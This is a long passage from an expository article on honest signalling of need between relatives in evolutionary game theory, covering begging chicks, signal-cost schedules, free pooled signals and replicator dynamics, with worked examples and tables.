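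Silence can also be a bad equilibrium, as in the example where both parties would gain from honest signalling. But a population can leave silence more easily than honest signalling. While no chick cries, being willing to respond does not reduce a parent's fitness, so responsive parents can become more common by chance. Honest signalling cannot drift away like this once the cost of a cry is even slightly above the minimum, because any party that changes alone does strictly worse.

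### Counting survivors instead of inclusive fitness

Inclusive fitness counts each party's survival twice, once in full in its own total and once multiplied by k in the other party's. The loss from signalling might come from this double counting. We can check this by adding up plain survival chances for the running example with half the chicks needy.

Under honest signalling, a needy chick survives with probability 0.65 and a healthy one with probability 0.5, for an average of 0.575. The parent survives with probability 0.7 if its chick is needy and 1 if its chick is healthy, for an average of 0.85. The total is 1.425. In the silent nest the chick always survives and the parent survives with probability 0.7, for a total of 1.70. If we take the numbers literally, 100 pairs would have about 142 survivors with honest signalling and 170 without it.

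Total survival must fall whenever both players lose inclusive fitness, because their inclusive fitnesses add up to (1 + k) times their total survival.

The parent's own survival chance, however, rises from 0.70 to 0.85. It is worse off only because it has a stake in the chick, whose chance falls from 1 to 0.575. A parent with no such stake would benefit from the change, but it would not have fed the chick in the first place. Both players are therefore worse off only when each one's stake in the other is counted.

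The fall of 0.275 in total survival also has two causes. Crying accounts for 0.175. The other 0.10 comes from moving meals from healthy chicks to parents, since a meal adds 0.5 to a healthy chick's survival and only 0.3 to a parent's. Even if crying itself did not reduce a chick's survival, total survival under honest signalling would be 1.60, still below the silent nest's 1.70.

### What the comparison leaves out

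Bergstrom and Lachmann's static analysis compares equilibria without describing how a population would reach either one, and its stability test applies only where nearly everyone already signals honestly. Huttegger and Zollman argue in *Methodology in Biological Game Theory* that biologists often treat an explanation of why a behaviour persists as if it also explained how the behaviour arose. The welfare comparison shows what a population loses if it ends up with honest signalling, but not how likely that outcome is.

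The method also assumes that effects on fitness add together, but a chick worn out by crying might benefit more or less from a meal than a rested one. The figures come from a game with one chick, whereas many parents feed a whole brood. Johnstone (1999), in *Signaling of need, sibling competition, and the cost of honesty*, accepts that the cost of fully honest begging may often be very high, and examines what changes when siblings compete for food.

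A more important assumption is that a cry costs a needy chick as much as it would cost a liar. Számadó, Czégel and Zachar (2019) point out in *One problem, too many solutions* that the usual predictions about the cost of begging hold only if the cost does not depend on the chick's condition. If it does depend on condition, a lie could cost a healthy chick 0.35 while an honest cry costs a needy chick much less.

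In the running example, lowering the cost of the signal could make the parent better off than it would be without signalling, but not the chick. With half the chicks needy, the information is worth 0.025 to the parent and its share of the cost is a quarter of a needy chick's, so the parent gains if an honest cry costs less than 0.1. The chick loses even if an honest cry costs nothing. Its inclusive fitness would be 1.175, compared with 1.35 without signalling, because the parent would use the information to stop feeding it when it is healthy.

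## The game with many degrees of need

The two-state game has only needy and healthy signallers, and both players know the donor's condition. Real hunger comes in degrees, and a chick may not know how well its parent has eaten. In 1992, Rufus Johnstone and Alan Grafen published a version that allows for both. Its only free parameter is relatedness, so comparing signalling with silence no longer depends on invented survival chances.

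Let x be the signaller's chance of surviving without the resource, and y the donor's. The two are independent, and each is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. Each player knows its own chance but not the other's. The signaller can choose how strong a signal to send. Stronger signals cost more, and the donor takes them as signs of greater need.

The algebra is easier in terms of what each player can gain or lose. The signaller's *need* is 1 − x, the survival chance it gains from the resource. The donor's *sacrifice* is 1 − y, the survival chance it loses by giving the resource. Need replaces a and b from the two-state game, and sacrifice replaces d.

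### When the donor gives

A donor that gives has an inclusive fitness of y + k, because the signaller then survives. A donor that keeps the resource has 1 + kx. If it knows x, it therefore gives when

y > 1 − k + kx

The donor gives up the resource if its own sacrifice, y, is less than k times the signaller's need. With k = 0.5, a parent whose chick has a need of 0.8 gives up the meal if its own sacrifice is below 0.4. Since every value of y is equally likely, a signaller's chance of getting the resource is k times its need. Even a chick that will certainly die without the meal gets it only half the time, because half of all parents need the food too badly themselves.

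A donor that receives no information has to guess. Its payoff rises in proportion to x, so only the average signaller matters to it, and the average x is one half. Putting this into the condition above gives

y > 1 − k/2

A guessing parent ignores the chick but still considers its own condition. At k = 0.5, it gives the meal away if its own chance of surviving without it is above 0.75, and otherwise keeps it.

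Informed and guessing donors give equally often, in a fraction k/2 of meetings. The information changes only which signallers get the resource. At k = 0.5, donors give in a quarter of meetings, and the information changes the outcome in one meeting in eight. In half of these cases, a very needy signaller gets a resource that a guessing donor would have kept, and in the other half, a signaller with little need doesn't get one that a guessing donor would have given.

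A signaller that receives the resource gains an amount equal to its need but loses k times the donor's sacrifice, so it wants the resource only if the sacrifice is less than its need divided by k. The donor gives only if the sacrifice is less than the signaller's need multiplied by k. At k = 0.5, a chick with a need of 0.2 wants the meal if the parent's sacrifice is below 0.4, but the parent gives it only if the sacrifice is below 0.1. If the sacrifice is between 0.1 and 0.4, the chick has a motive to exaggerate its need.

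### Building the cost schedule

In the two-state game, one signal cost had to prevent one kind of lie. Here every signaller could claim to be slightly needier than it is, so honesty requires a schedule of costs that makes each such exaggeration unprofitable. Bergstrom and Lachmann derive the schedule with calculus, but the argument has only four steps. Suppose a signaller with need n claims a need of n + e, where e is very small.

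1. The donor accepts a sacrifice of up to k times the need it believes in, so the lie raises the largest acceptable sacrifice by ke. Because donors are evenly spread, the signaller's chance of getting the resource also rises by ke.
2. The extra gifts come from donors who were only just unwilling to give, and whose sacrifice is therefore about kn. From each such gift the signaller gains n and loses k × kn, for a net gain of (1 − k²)n.
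3. Multiplying the two gives the gain from the lie, k(1 − k²)n × e. The signal that goes with the higher claim must cost at least this much more than the honest one.
4. A signaller with no need has nothing to gain from the resource, so its signal can be free. Adding up the increments from a need of zero to a need of n gives k(1 − k²)n²/2.

In terms of x, the cheapest honest schedule is

c(x) = k(1 − k²)(1 − x)²/2

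At k = 0.5, the signal's cost is 0.1875 times the square of the need. The cost is 0.0075 for a chick with a need of 0.2, about 0.047 for one with a need of 0.5, and 0.1875 for one that will die without the meal. When need is evenly spread, the average of the squared need is one third, so the average cost is k(1 − k²)/6, as Johnstone and Grafen had already calculated. At k = 0.5, the average cost is 0.0625.

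The steps above rule out only small lies, but large ones also leave the signaller worse off. Under this schedule, a signaller with need n that claims a need of n′ does worse by k(n′ − n)²/2 than if it had signalled honestly. A chick with a need of 0.5 that begs as if its need were 0.9 has a net loss of 0.04, as does one that begs as if its need were 0.1. Every signaller does strictly best by sending the signal that matches its need, although the penalty for a slight exaggeration is tiny.

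At each level of need, the signal's cost is (1/k − k) times the donor's expected sacrifice. A donor facing need n gives with probability kn and sacrifices kn/2 on average when it does, so its expected sacrifice is k²n²/2. Nöldeke and Samuelson found the same factor in their models of parents and offspring. When k = 0.5, the factor is 1.5, so each chick gives up 1.5 times as much survival by begging as its parent gives up on average by feeding it.

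### Cost against value

The alternative is an equilibrium in which nobody signals and donors guess. Bergstrom and Lachmann calculate how much better an informed donor's decisions are for each player than a guessing donor's:

- value of information to the signaller: (2k − k³)/24
- value of information to the donor: k²/24

Both are positive, whereas in the running example, with half the chicks needy, the information itself harmed the chick. Here a signaller loses some meals when it needs little and gains as many when it needs a lot, which benefits it on average. Signalling therefore leaves it worse off only if the signal's cost exceeds this benefit.

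The signaller pays k(1 − k²)/6 on average, and the donor bears k times as much. Setting cost above value gives a threshold for each:

- The signaller loses from signalling if 4(1 − k²) > 2 − k², which means k < √(2/3), or about 0.816.
- The donor loses from signalling if 4(1 − k²) > 1, which means k < √3/2, or about 0.866.

When k is below 0.816, both players are worse off with signalling than in silence. This range covers parents and offspring, full siblings, more distant relatives, and even full sisters among ants and bees, whose unusual genetics give them a relatedness of 0.75. Bergstrom and Lachmann conclude that signalling in this game is too costly in most biologically plausible cases. In the two-state game both players could gain with plausible-looking numbers, but here only identical twins, clones, close inbreeding or some stake other than kinship could make k high enough.

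| k | Average signal cost | Value to signaller | Donor's share of cost | Value to donor | Who loses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 0.0391 | 0.0202 | 0.0098 | 0.0026 | Both |
| 0.5 | 0.0625 | 0.0365 | 0.0313 | 0.0104 | Both |
| 0.75 | 0.0547 | 0.0449 | 0.0410 | 0.0234 | Both |
| 0.85 | 0.0393 | 0.0452 | 0.0334 | 0.0301 | Donor only |
| 0.9 | 0.0285 | 0.0446 | 0.0257 | 0.0338 | Neither |

The average cost is highest when k is about 0.58, which is close to the value for close family. When k is small, donors rarely give, so exaggeration wins few extra gifts and a small signal cost is enough to discourage it. When k is close to 1, the two players nearly agree about who should have the resource, so the signaller has little reason to exaggerate.

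At k = 0.5, the signaller's inclusive fitness is ½ + 7k/6 = 1.083 with honest signalling and ½ + 5k/4 − k³/8 = 1.109 with guessing. The donor's is 1 + k/2 + k⁴/6 = 1.260 with signalling and 1 + k/2 + k²/8 = 1.281 with guessing. Both are roughly 2% worse off with signalling than with guessing, a much smaller loss than in the two-state example.

Whether signalling looks like an improvement depends on what it is compared with. Both players do better with signalling than they would if donors never gave, which would leave the signaller with 1.00 and the donor with 1.25. But never giving is not an equilibrium in this game, because a parent that is almost certain to survive without the meal does better to hand it over, whether or not the chick begs.

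### Which signallers and donors lose

Some signallers gain from honest signalling, even though signallers do worse on average. At k = 0.5, the 87% of signallers whose need is between about 0.07 and 0.93 do worse under honest signalling. The neediest 7% gain because the extra meals are worth more to them than the heavy cost of their signals. The least needy 7% also gain, because parents who have to guess sometimes give them food that they would rather the parent kept, and honest signalling prevents this at almost no cost to them.

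The only donors that gain are the 15% whose sacrifice lies between about 0.18 and 0.32. Their decision really depends on the signaller's need. A donor that can easily spare the resource would give it to nearly everyone anyway. A donor whose sacrifice is above 0.5 would never give it, so information about need is useless to it, but its relative still gives up fitness to signal because it cannot see the donor's condition. At k = 0.5, half of all signalling goes to donors that will keep the resource whatever the signal.

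### How a rare type raises the cost for all others

As in the two-state game, the cost of an honest signal does not depend on how common each level of need is. With many degrees of need, a rare type affects the cost of more signals, because each signal's cost includes all the increments below it.

Take an invented example in which k = 0.5 and every chick is in serious trouble, with needs spread evenly from 0.8 to 1. No chick would gain by posing as the least needy one, so that chick's signal can cost nothing. The other chicks' signals carry a cost only for the amount by which their need exceeds 0.8. The average signal cost is 0.0325.

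Now suppose one chick in a thousand has a need of 0.4. If it signals honestly, it gets the meal when its parent's sacrifice is below 0.2. If it signals a need of 0.8 instead, it also gets the meal when the sacrifice is between 0.2 and 0.4. That happens a fifth of the time, and the chick's average net gain is then 0.4 − 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.25, so the lie is worth 0.05. The signal for a need of 0.8 must therefore cost at least 0.05. Every stronger signal must also cost 0.05 more, or the chicks with a need of 0.8 would switch to it.

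The average cost for the other 999 chicks rises from 0.0325 to 0.0825, although nothing about them has changed. The value of the information hardly changes: it was about 0.0015 for the average chick before the newcomer arrived and is still below 0.002 afterwards. If rare chicks occur at every degree of need below 0.8, the average cost for the common ones reaches 0.1525, nearly five times the original figure.

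A rare type has this effect only if it has a motive to lie. A perfectly healthy chick would rather the parent kept the meal, so adding one to this population, without any chicks of intermediate health, would not raise the cost of anyone's signal.

Bergstrom and Lachmann suggest that the common signallers would instead use less costly signals, and the rare one would always cheat by copying them. Because the cheat is rare, the donor would lose little by believing it. Lachmann and Bergstrom later showed that when rare signallers share a signal with common ones in this way, its cost can fall greatly, and in the same game some shared signals can have no cost.

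### What depends on the even spread

The informed donor's rule, y > 1 − k + kx, holds for any distribution of x and y. The guessing rule also generalises, with the average need replacing one half. The cost schedule still does not depend on how common each degree of need is, provided that every degree occurs at least occasionally. The squared form of the schedule depends on the even spread of donors, and the figures 0.816 and 0.866 depend on the even spread of both players.

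If donors remain evenly spread but signallers do not, the thresholds depend on how varied need is relative to its average. This is measured by v, the variance of need divided by the square of its mean. The formulas for cost and value imply that the signaller loses from signalling if v < 1 − k², and the donor loses if v < (1 − k²)/k². For an even spread from 0 to 1, v is one third, which gives the earlier thresholds of k = 0.816 for the signaller and k = 0.866 for the donor.

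At k = 0.5, the signaller gains if v is above 0.75 and the donor gains if v is above 3, so both gain only if need is very unequal. Suppose some chicks will die without the meal and nearly all the others need almost nothing. The chicks then gain from honest signalling on average if fewer than about 57% of them would die without the meal, but the parents gain only if fewer than 25% would. In a population where most chicks are moderately hungry, v is small and both lose from signalling.

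Frankel and Kartik reach a similar conclusion about workers who signal their ability to employers. Separation is worth the signalling cost only if the workers differ enough, and in one version of their model the answer depends on this same ratio of standard deviation to mean. Their measure of waste again does not reflect how much the signallers differ. In the present game at k = 0.5, it is three sevenths, or about 43%, for every signaller with any need.

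A different distribution of donors changes the schedule of signal costs. In Bergstrom and Lachmann's general formula, the cost rises more from one signal to the next where many donors are close to the margin between giving and keeping, because a small exaggeration then changes many decisions. Where few donors are near the margin, the rise can be small. In the extreme case where every donor makes the same known sacrifice d, as in the two-state game, the schedule has a single jump. Signallers whose need is above d/k all incur a cost of (1/k − k)d, and the others incur none.

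With the running example's values of d = 0.3 and k = 0.5, this jump is 0.45, whereas the minimum honest cost with two states was 0.35. The donor's sacrifice and the relatedness are the same in both games, but the chick most tempted to lie in the two-state game had a need of 0.5. When need takes every value, some chick has a need just below 0.6, the point at which the parent would start to feed it, and that chick has more to gain from lying.

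All these schedules, and the thresholds of 0.816 and 0.866, assume that a signal of given strength costs every signaller the same. Számadó and colleagues study a related model in which the parent can give the chick any share of its food. They show that if the cost of begging can vary with the chick's condition, infinitely many cost schedules keep begging honest. One makes the cost proportional to what the chick gains instead of what the parent loses, and mixtures of the two also work. In some of these schedules, the honest signal has a negative cost for part of the population, so those chicks would benefit from sending it even if the parent ignored it. *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* extends the result to a general class of models that includes Grafen's.

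This is because the first three steps of the derivation fix only the extra cost a chick must bear to exaggerate. When all chicks face the same cost for a given signal, these extra costs add up from one level of need to the next, and the neediest chick bears the total. This need not happen when costs vary with condition. Számadó and colleagues therefore argue that biologists can learn little from measuring the cost of begging unless they also measure how it varies with the chick's condition.

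## Free signals that group several degrees of need together

In the game with many degrees of need, full honesty substantially lowers chicks' fitness because each chick has to distinguish itself from one that is slightly less hungry. If chicks with similar needs made the same cry, they would not lose fitness by distinguishing themselves from one another. Lachmann and Bergstrom showed in 1998 that such partial pooling can be stable. Earlier models missed this because they assumed that the signal rises smoothly with need and solved a differential equation, a method that excludes any strategy where the signal jumps from one level to another.

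Bergstrom and Lachmann (1998) showed in *Signalling Among Relatives. III. Talk is cheap* that some signals shared by several degrees of need can be free, and that everyone does better with them than with the alternatives biologists had studied before.

### Which groupings can be stable

A parent that hears a shared cry knows only which group the chick belongs to, so it treats the chick as an average member of that group, just as a guessing parent treats every chick as an average chick. It gives if its own sacrifice is less than k times the average need of the chicks that make that cry.

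Extra food benefits a needier chick more, so if a chick with a need of 0.4 prefers the cry that brings more food, every needier chick does too. Chicks that give the same cry must therefore occupy an unbroken stretch of the scale of need. Lachmann and Bergstrom also prove the converse, that any division of the scale into unbroken stretches is an equilibrium for some set of signal costs, as long as donors occur in every condition.

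Free signals that group degrees of need together allow infinitely many equilibria. In one, which Lachmann and Bergstrom call Zeno's partition, the less needy half of signallers share one signal, the next quarter share a second, the next eighth a third, and so on without end. In a smaller example, signallers are desperate, needy or healthy. These three types can be grouped in five ways, and all can be stable except the one that puts desperate and healthy signallers together and leaves the needy ones apart. Two populations in identical circumstances could therefore end up with different "languages", as the two researchers put it.

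Grouping can also keep a rare type from raising the cost for everyone else. Suppose half the signallers in their example are desperate, with a survival chance of 0.3 without the resource, and half are needy, with a chance of 0.6. Half the donors have a chance of 0.7 without it and half have 0.9. At k = 0.5, the needy can signal for free, while the desperate need a signal costing at least 0.125. If a single healthy signaller with a chance of 0.9 joins them and all three types are to remain distinct, the cost rises to 0.025 for the needy and 0.15 for the desperate. If the healthy signaller uses the same signal as the needy instead, the original costs still work.

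### Where the border lies when both messages are free

Suppose chicks can send only two messages, "needy" and "not needy", in the game where every degree of need and every donor's sacrifice from 0 to 1 is equally likely. Chicks whose need is above some level n send "needy", and those below it send "not needy". A chick whose need is exactly n must do equally well with either message. If it did better with "needy", chicks with slightly less need would too, and the border would move. We can therefore find n by setting what this chick gains from sending "needy" equal to what it loses.

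1. The average need is (1 + n)/2 in the "needy" group and n/2 in the other. Parents give to the first if their sacrifice is below k(1 + n)/2, and to the second if it is below kn/2.
2. The difference between these two limits is k/2. Saying "needy" therefore raises a chick's chance of a meal by k/2, wherever the border is.
3. The parents whose decision depends on the message have sacrifices between the two limits, with an average of k(1 + 2n)/4.
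4. From each extra meal, the border chick gains n and loses k times that average sacrifice.

The "needy" message must cost k/2 times the net gain in step 4. For it to be free, the net gain has to be zero, so n = k²(1 + 2n)/4, which gives

n = k²/(4 − 2k²)

If x is the chick's chance of surviving without the meal, the border is at x = (1 − 3k²/4)/(1 − k²/2). At k = 0.5, x is about 0.929, so the need is about 0.071.

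A chick on either side of this border does worse by lying. If a chick with a need of 0.03 said "needy", its chance of a meal would rise by 25 percentage points, but each extra meal would reduce its inclusive fitness by about 0.04, because the parent's loss, weighted by the chick's stake in the parent, would exceed the chick's own gain. If a chick with a need of 0.2 said "not needy", it would miss meals worth about 0.13 each. Since both messages are free, only the chick's stake in its parent keeps it honest.

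If the border were at a need below 0.071, the "not needy" message would have to be the costly one. Chicks just above the border would get food that their parents could not easily spare, and would rather decline it. Lachmann and Bergstrom show that this can happen even at k = 1, where the two parties have no conflict. Suppose signallers with a need above 0.1 share one message and the rest share another. A signaller with a need of 0.2 then gets the response suited to an average need of 0.55. The response for the other group, whose average need is 0.05, would suit both parties better, so the signaller would tell a white lie and send that group's message if it were free.

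### The payoffs at k = 0.5

Calculating from these rules with the border at 0.071 gives an average need of about 0.536 for the "needy" group and about 0.036 for the other group. Parents give to chicks in the needy group if their sacrifice is below 0.268, and to the others only if it is below 0.018. A parent guessing without a signal uses a threshold of 0.25 for every chick.

| Arrangement | Share of the information's value | Average signal cost | Signaller | Donor |
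|---|---|---|---|---|
| Silence | none | 0 | 1.109 | 1.281 |
| Two free messages | 20% | 0 | 1.117 | 1.283 |
| Two messages, border at a need of 0.5 | 75% | 0.047 | 1.090 | 1.266 |
| A different signal for every need | 100% | 0.0625 | 1.083 | 1.260 |

Both players do better with the free messages than with silence, and much better than with full honesty. The calculation agrees with the 1998 papers. Setting Lachmann and Bergstrom's formula for the cost of a two-message system to zero gives the same border, and in their plot for k = 0.5 the signaller's net gain peaks where the cost is zero. Bergstrom and Lachmann also report the same ranking of the three main arrangements.

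"Better for both" again refers to averages, but nearly every individual signaller also does better with free messages than with costly ones, including about 99% of chicks at k = 0.5. A chick that will certainly die without the meal does about equally well either way. It gets the meal half the time with costly signals but gives up 0.1875 to ask for it, whereas with free messages it gets the meal only 27% of the time. About 6% of chicks, those with needs between roughly 0.07 and 0.13, just below the border, do slightly worse with free messages than with silence.

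### How little the parent learns

The drawback is that about 93% of chicks say "needy", so a parent that hears this message raises its estimate of the chick's need only from 0.5 to 0.536. The message changes the parent's decision in about one meeting in 30, while full information would change it in one in eight. Brilot and Johnstone (2002) made this objection in *Cost, competition and information in communication between relatives*. They argued that free signals can be more efficient than costly ones but are relatively uninformative, particularly when relatedness is low.

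Moving the border to the middle of the scale makes the message far more informative, so that it captures three quarters of the value of full information for both parent and chick. But a chick whose need is just below one half now has a strong motive to say "needy", so the message must cost about 0.094. Both players are then worse off than if the chick stayed silent, and only a little better off than with full honesty.

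Unreliable hearing can reduce this cost. Lachmann and Bergstrom use the same even split but let the donor mistake one message for the other a tenth of the time. The cost falls from about 0.09 to 0.06, because lies work less often and donors respond less strongly to what they hear. Working out the payoffs shows that the signaller's loss relative to silence shrinks from about 0.020 to 0.013, and the donor's from 0.016 to 0.010. Once the cost has adjusted, both players benefit from the donor's poor hearing, though any single donor would do better to hear more clearly.

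Adding more free messages hardly helps. With three messages at k = 0.5, the borders between them are at needs of about 0.072 and 0.005, so the extra message only divides the chicks that need almost nothing. Extending the calculation to any number of free messages shows that they can capture at most 3k²/(4 − k²) of the information's value. At k = 0.5 this limit is exactly one fifth, and two messages already capture 19.9%.

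| k | Signallers who say "needy" | Share of value, two free messages | Share of value, any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 98% | 4.8% | 4.8% |
| 0.5 | 93% | 19.9% | 20% |
| 0.75 | 80% | 47% | 49% |
| 0.9 | 66% | 67% | 76% |

So Brilot and Johnstone are right about low relatedness. Between half-siblings, at k = 0.25, free talk improves the signaller's inclusive fitness by only about 0.001 over silence. But this barely supports the case for costly signals, which leave the same signaller about 0.02 worse off than free talk does. In this version of the game, two free messages are better for both players than either silence or full honesty at any k up to about 0.96. Above that, the players' interests are so close that full honesty reduces fitness by almost nothing.

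Signals can also be honest at little or no cost without grouping degrees of need together. Lachmann and colleagues give a toy example in which signalling up to one's true quality costs nothing and signalling above it is fatal, so every signaller reveals its exact quality. This requires a cost that rises steeply just where exaggeration begins. If begging is costly mainly because it attracts predators, the cost is likely to be the same for a hungry chick and a fed one, and full honesty remains costly. A free signal shared by several degrees of need doesn't require the cost to rise in any particular way.

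### Why free talk fails with only two types

In the two-state game, a free message can be honest only if a healthy chick doesn't want the food, which means b is less than kd. If it does want the food, grouping can't help, because the only possible division is between the two types, and a healthy chick would send the needy chick's message to get fed.

Adding a third type of chick can change this. In the running example, a meal adds 0.9 to a needy chick's survival and 0.5 to a healthy one's, the parent's sacrifice is 0.3, and k = 0.5. Suppose there is also a nearly sated chick, whose survival the meal would raise by only 0.1, and the three types are equally common. The sated chick would lose 0.15 through the harm to its parent, more than the 0.1 it would gain, so it keeps quiet even if crying is free. The needy and healthy chicks both cry. The meal adds an average of 0.7 to the survival of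 a crying chick, which is more than the 0.6 needed to make up for the parent's sacrifice, so the parent feeds the chicks that cry and not the silent ones.

In this example, a parent that received no signals would feed no chicks, and average inclusive fitness would be 1.00 for the chick and 1.25 for the parent. The free cry raises these averages to about 1.37 and 1.28, even though the parent cannot tell which of the crying chicks are needy. Cries costly enough to separate the needy chicks from the healthy ones would give 1.13 and 1.24, which is worse for both than the free cry and worse for the parent than no signals at all.

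Whether a free cry works depends less on the number of types than on whether some chicks gain so little from the meal that they agree with the parent that it should keep the food. If the meal added 0.2 to the third chick's survival instead of 0.1, that chick would cry as well, and the cry would again carry no information. The free cry also fails if fewer than a quarter of the crying chicks are needy, because the parent then does better to ignore them.

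### How much need has to vary

Brilot and Johnstone's main criticism, in *The limits to cost-free signalling of need between relatives* (2003), is that the stability of free signalling is highly sensitive to how need is distributed among both signallers and receivers. They found that free signalling is likely to be stable only if need varies so widely that the least needy individuals would gain much less from the resource than the neediest.

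The continuous game shows roughly how widely need must vary for a free signal to work. Suppose the neediest chick still has a need of 1, but the least needy has a need above zero, with the rest evenly spread between them. Repeating the border calculation shows that a free border exists only if the neediest chick stands to gain more than (4 − 3k²)/k² times as much as the least needy one. This ratio is 61 for half-siblings (k = 0.25), 13 at k = 0.5, and about 4 at k = 0.75. A brood in which every chick is at least moderately hungry doesn't meet this condition at k = 0.5, so its chicks have no free message.

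Brilot and Johnstone therefore expect free signalling to depend on the age of the chicks. Early in growth, parents can more easily meet the brood's demands and chicks are more likely to eat until they are full, so some chicks in the nest don't want the next meal. Later, when chicks are full less often, Brilot and Johnstone think informative free signals are unlikely to persist. The 1998 result would then describe one stage of a chick's life, at least in species whose parents feed their young in the nest.

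### When chicks compete

According to Brilot and Johnstone's 2002 paper, competition makes each chick less inclined to display, and a free signal generally carries more information when more chicks compete.

A simplified example, separate from their model, shows how this can happen. A parent has one meal and two chicks, with k = 0.5 between them, and always feeds one of them. It favours a chick that says "needy" and picks at random if both or neither do. Whatever its sibling says, a chick that says "needy" raises its own chance of the meal by 50 percentage points and lowers its sibling's by the same amount. The sibling's need averages one half, so saying "needy" is worthwhile only for a chick whose own need is above 0.25. A quarter of chicks therefore say "not needy", compared with 7% in the game with one chick. The share is larger because a sibling loses more on average by missing the meal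 than a parent who could be swayed in the one-chick game would lose by giving it up.

The free messages also help the parent feed the needier chick. With two chicks, the average need of the one fed would be 0.5 if the parent chose at random and 0.667 if it always knew which was needier. With the messages, the average is about 0.594, which is more than half of the possible improvement. As the brood grows, the border rises from a need of 0.25 towards one third. But in a large brood, many chicks say "needy" at once, and the parent has to choose among them without knowing which is neediest.

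### Whether finer signals would break up the groups

Some chicks in a group that shares a signal would like to stand out from it. In the two-message example at k = 0.5, the "needy" group covers needs from 0.071 to 1. The neediest chick in this group would give up as much as 0.19 of its survival chance to have its parent recognise its true need.

Broom and Ruxton (2013), in *On the evolutionary stability of zero-cost pooled-equilibrium signals*, argue that the groups break down if signals can vary continuously. A more complex signal then invades, because some members of a group benefit from showing how they differ from the others. Groups are stable only if something physical limits the range of possible signals. They suggest that such limits, and therefore partial pooling, are uncommon in nature.

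Lachmann and Bergstrom had anticipated part of this objection. Whether a new signal spreads and breaks up the groups depends on how donors respond when they first meet it, and the definition of an equilibrium does not specify that response. If parents treat an unfamiliar cry the same as the existing "needy" cry, a chick that invents one gains nothing. The standard models of fully honest signalling don't predict how a receiver will respond to a signal that nobody has used before either. Broom and Ruxton's argument is therefore strongest where parents already respond more to louder or longer cries, because a chick that begs slightly harder than its group will then get more food straight away.

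## Which outcome evolution and learning reach

In the running example with half the chicks needy, silence and costly honesty are both equilibria, and both players do better in silence. Natural selection favours whichever strategies do best against the current mix of partners, regardless of which equilibrium is better for both players. According to Huttegger and Zollman, Bergstrom and Lachmann thought it would be odd for evolution to lead from the better state to the worse one, but to predict the outcome we need a model of how the mix of strategies changes.

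### Replicator dynamics and basins of attraction

The simplest such model is the *replicator dynamics*. It assumes very large populations in which chicks and parents meet at random. A strategy becomes more common when it does better than the average of its own population, and rarer when it does worse. If x is a strategy's share among the chicks, then

rate of change of x = x × (fitness of the strategy − average fitness of chicks)

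and parents follow the same rule. Each chick strategy's fitness depends on the current mix of parents, and each parent strategy's fitness on the current mix of chicks, so the two populations change together.

In the running example, half the chicks are needy and a cry costs 0.35. Suppose 20% of chicks never cry and the rest cry when needy, while 70% of parents feed every chick and the rest feed only after a cry. The silent chicks have an average inclusive fitness of 1.185 and the others 1.1225. To get each strategy's share in the next generation, we multiply its current share by its fitness and divide by the population's average fitness, so silent chicks rise from 20% to 20.9%. Parents that feed every chick do slightly worse than those that wait for a cry (1.13 against 1.14), and their share falls from 70% to 69.8%. Their share starts rising once more than a third of chicks are silent, and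 the population ends up with silent chicks and parents that feed them all.

Now suppose that 80% of chicks are silent but only 20% of parents feed every chick. This population still ends in costly honesty. Silent chicks usually go hungry, so crying spreads before enough parents switch to feeding every chick.

The *basin of attraction* of an outcome is the set of starting mixtures that lead to it. Solving the equations for these four strategies shows that a little over half of all starting mixtures lead to silence and the rest to costly honesty. The starting mix of parents matters most, because the chicks' payoffs differ by more than the parents' do, which makes the chicks change faster.

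Researchers often treat the size of an outcome's basin of attraction as the probability of reaching that outcome. This assumes that every starting mixture of strategies is equally likely, but nobody knows how real populations started. Basins also depend on the rule by which the population changes. *Basins of Attraction*, a theoretical study of learning rules in games, attributes the differences in basins between rules partly to misleading strategies, which give small differences between the rules time to accumulate.

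The replicator dynamics can describe learning as well as evolution. They are the continuous-time version of multiplicative weights, a standard learning algorithm in which a player gradually shifts towards actions that have given high payoffs (*Sink equilibria and the attractors of learning in games*, 2025).

### Silence against costly honesty

In 2010, Huttegger and Zollman applied the replicator dynamics to the full Sidney game, with all four strategies on each side. They looked at games in which the two parties' interests partly conflict and honest signalling is the only evolutionarily stable strategy, so Maynard Smith's method would predict honesty. They found that populations were more likely to reach silent pooling, and in some cases fewer than 20% of random starting populations reached honest signalling.

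Even when parent and chick are clones and so have identical interests, many populations end up silent, especially if need is very common or very rare. Communication can also fall short in a simpler game devised by the philosopher David Lewis, where signals are free and both parties always want the same response. With two equally likely states, practically every population learns to communicate, but with three, about 5% of starting populations get stuck with a signal that covers more than one state.

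Huttegger and Zollman mainly object that the usual explanation of honesty replaces the puzzle of why signals stay honest with the puzzle of how they evolved. If the high cost that keeps signals honest also makes them hard to evolve, it probably isn't the right explanation for the honest signals we see.

The running example shows why cost makes honesty harder to reach. A needy chick gains 0.75 in inclusive fitness from a meal. If parents either give in response to cries or never give, a cry that costs 0.35 raises the chick's inclusive fitness only when at least 47% of parents respond. At a cost of 0.7, which is also compatible with stable honesty, at least 93% must respond.

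Random starting populations often contain many responsive parents, which favours signalling. In *The Effects of Finite Populations and Selection on the Emergence of Signaling*, Harrington, Ozisik and Pollack instead began with populations in which 97% of signallers never signalled and 97% of donors never gave. For each kind of equilibrium, they drew a million sets of payoffs that allowed it and checked whether the population reached it within 1,000 generations. Honest signalling was the hardest kind to reach.

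Earlier work on begging had raised similar doubts. In 1998, Rodríguez-Gironés, Enquist and Cotton published a paper on the "instability" of models in which signalling resolves parent-offspring conflict. Kane and Zollman cite it among the papers showing that both parties can do better without signalling. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi describe a begging model by Rodríguez-Gironés and colleagues with an equilibrium in which chicks do not beg and parents still provide the best amount of food.

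### A search with artificial genes

A genetic algorithm is a computer search that imitates evolution by keeping a population of candidate strategies, copying the more successful ones and mutating some of the copies. In *Exploring the dynamics of biological game theory models with genetic algorithms*, Hamblin (2007) used one to test Johnstone and Grafen's 1993 version of the game, in which some signallers are close relatives of the donor (relatedness 0.5) and a minority are more distant (0.2). Johnstone and Grafen had shown that a partly dishonest outcome could be stable, with close relatives signalling only when needy, distant relatives always signalling, and the donor believing every signal. Biologists have often cited this result as proof that signals need only be "honest on average".

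Hamblin found that this outcome was not stable at the payoffs Johnstone and Grafen used as their example, so he lowered the distant relatives' signal cost from 0.3 to 0.1 to make it stable. He then gave each simulated animal six genes, two for how it acts as a donor and four for how it signals as a close or distant relative. Each run had 100 animals and lasted 500 generations. He varied the mutation rate and the share of the starting population that used the signalling strategy across 21,000 runs.

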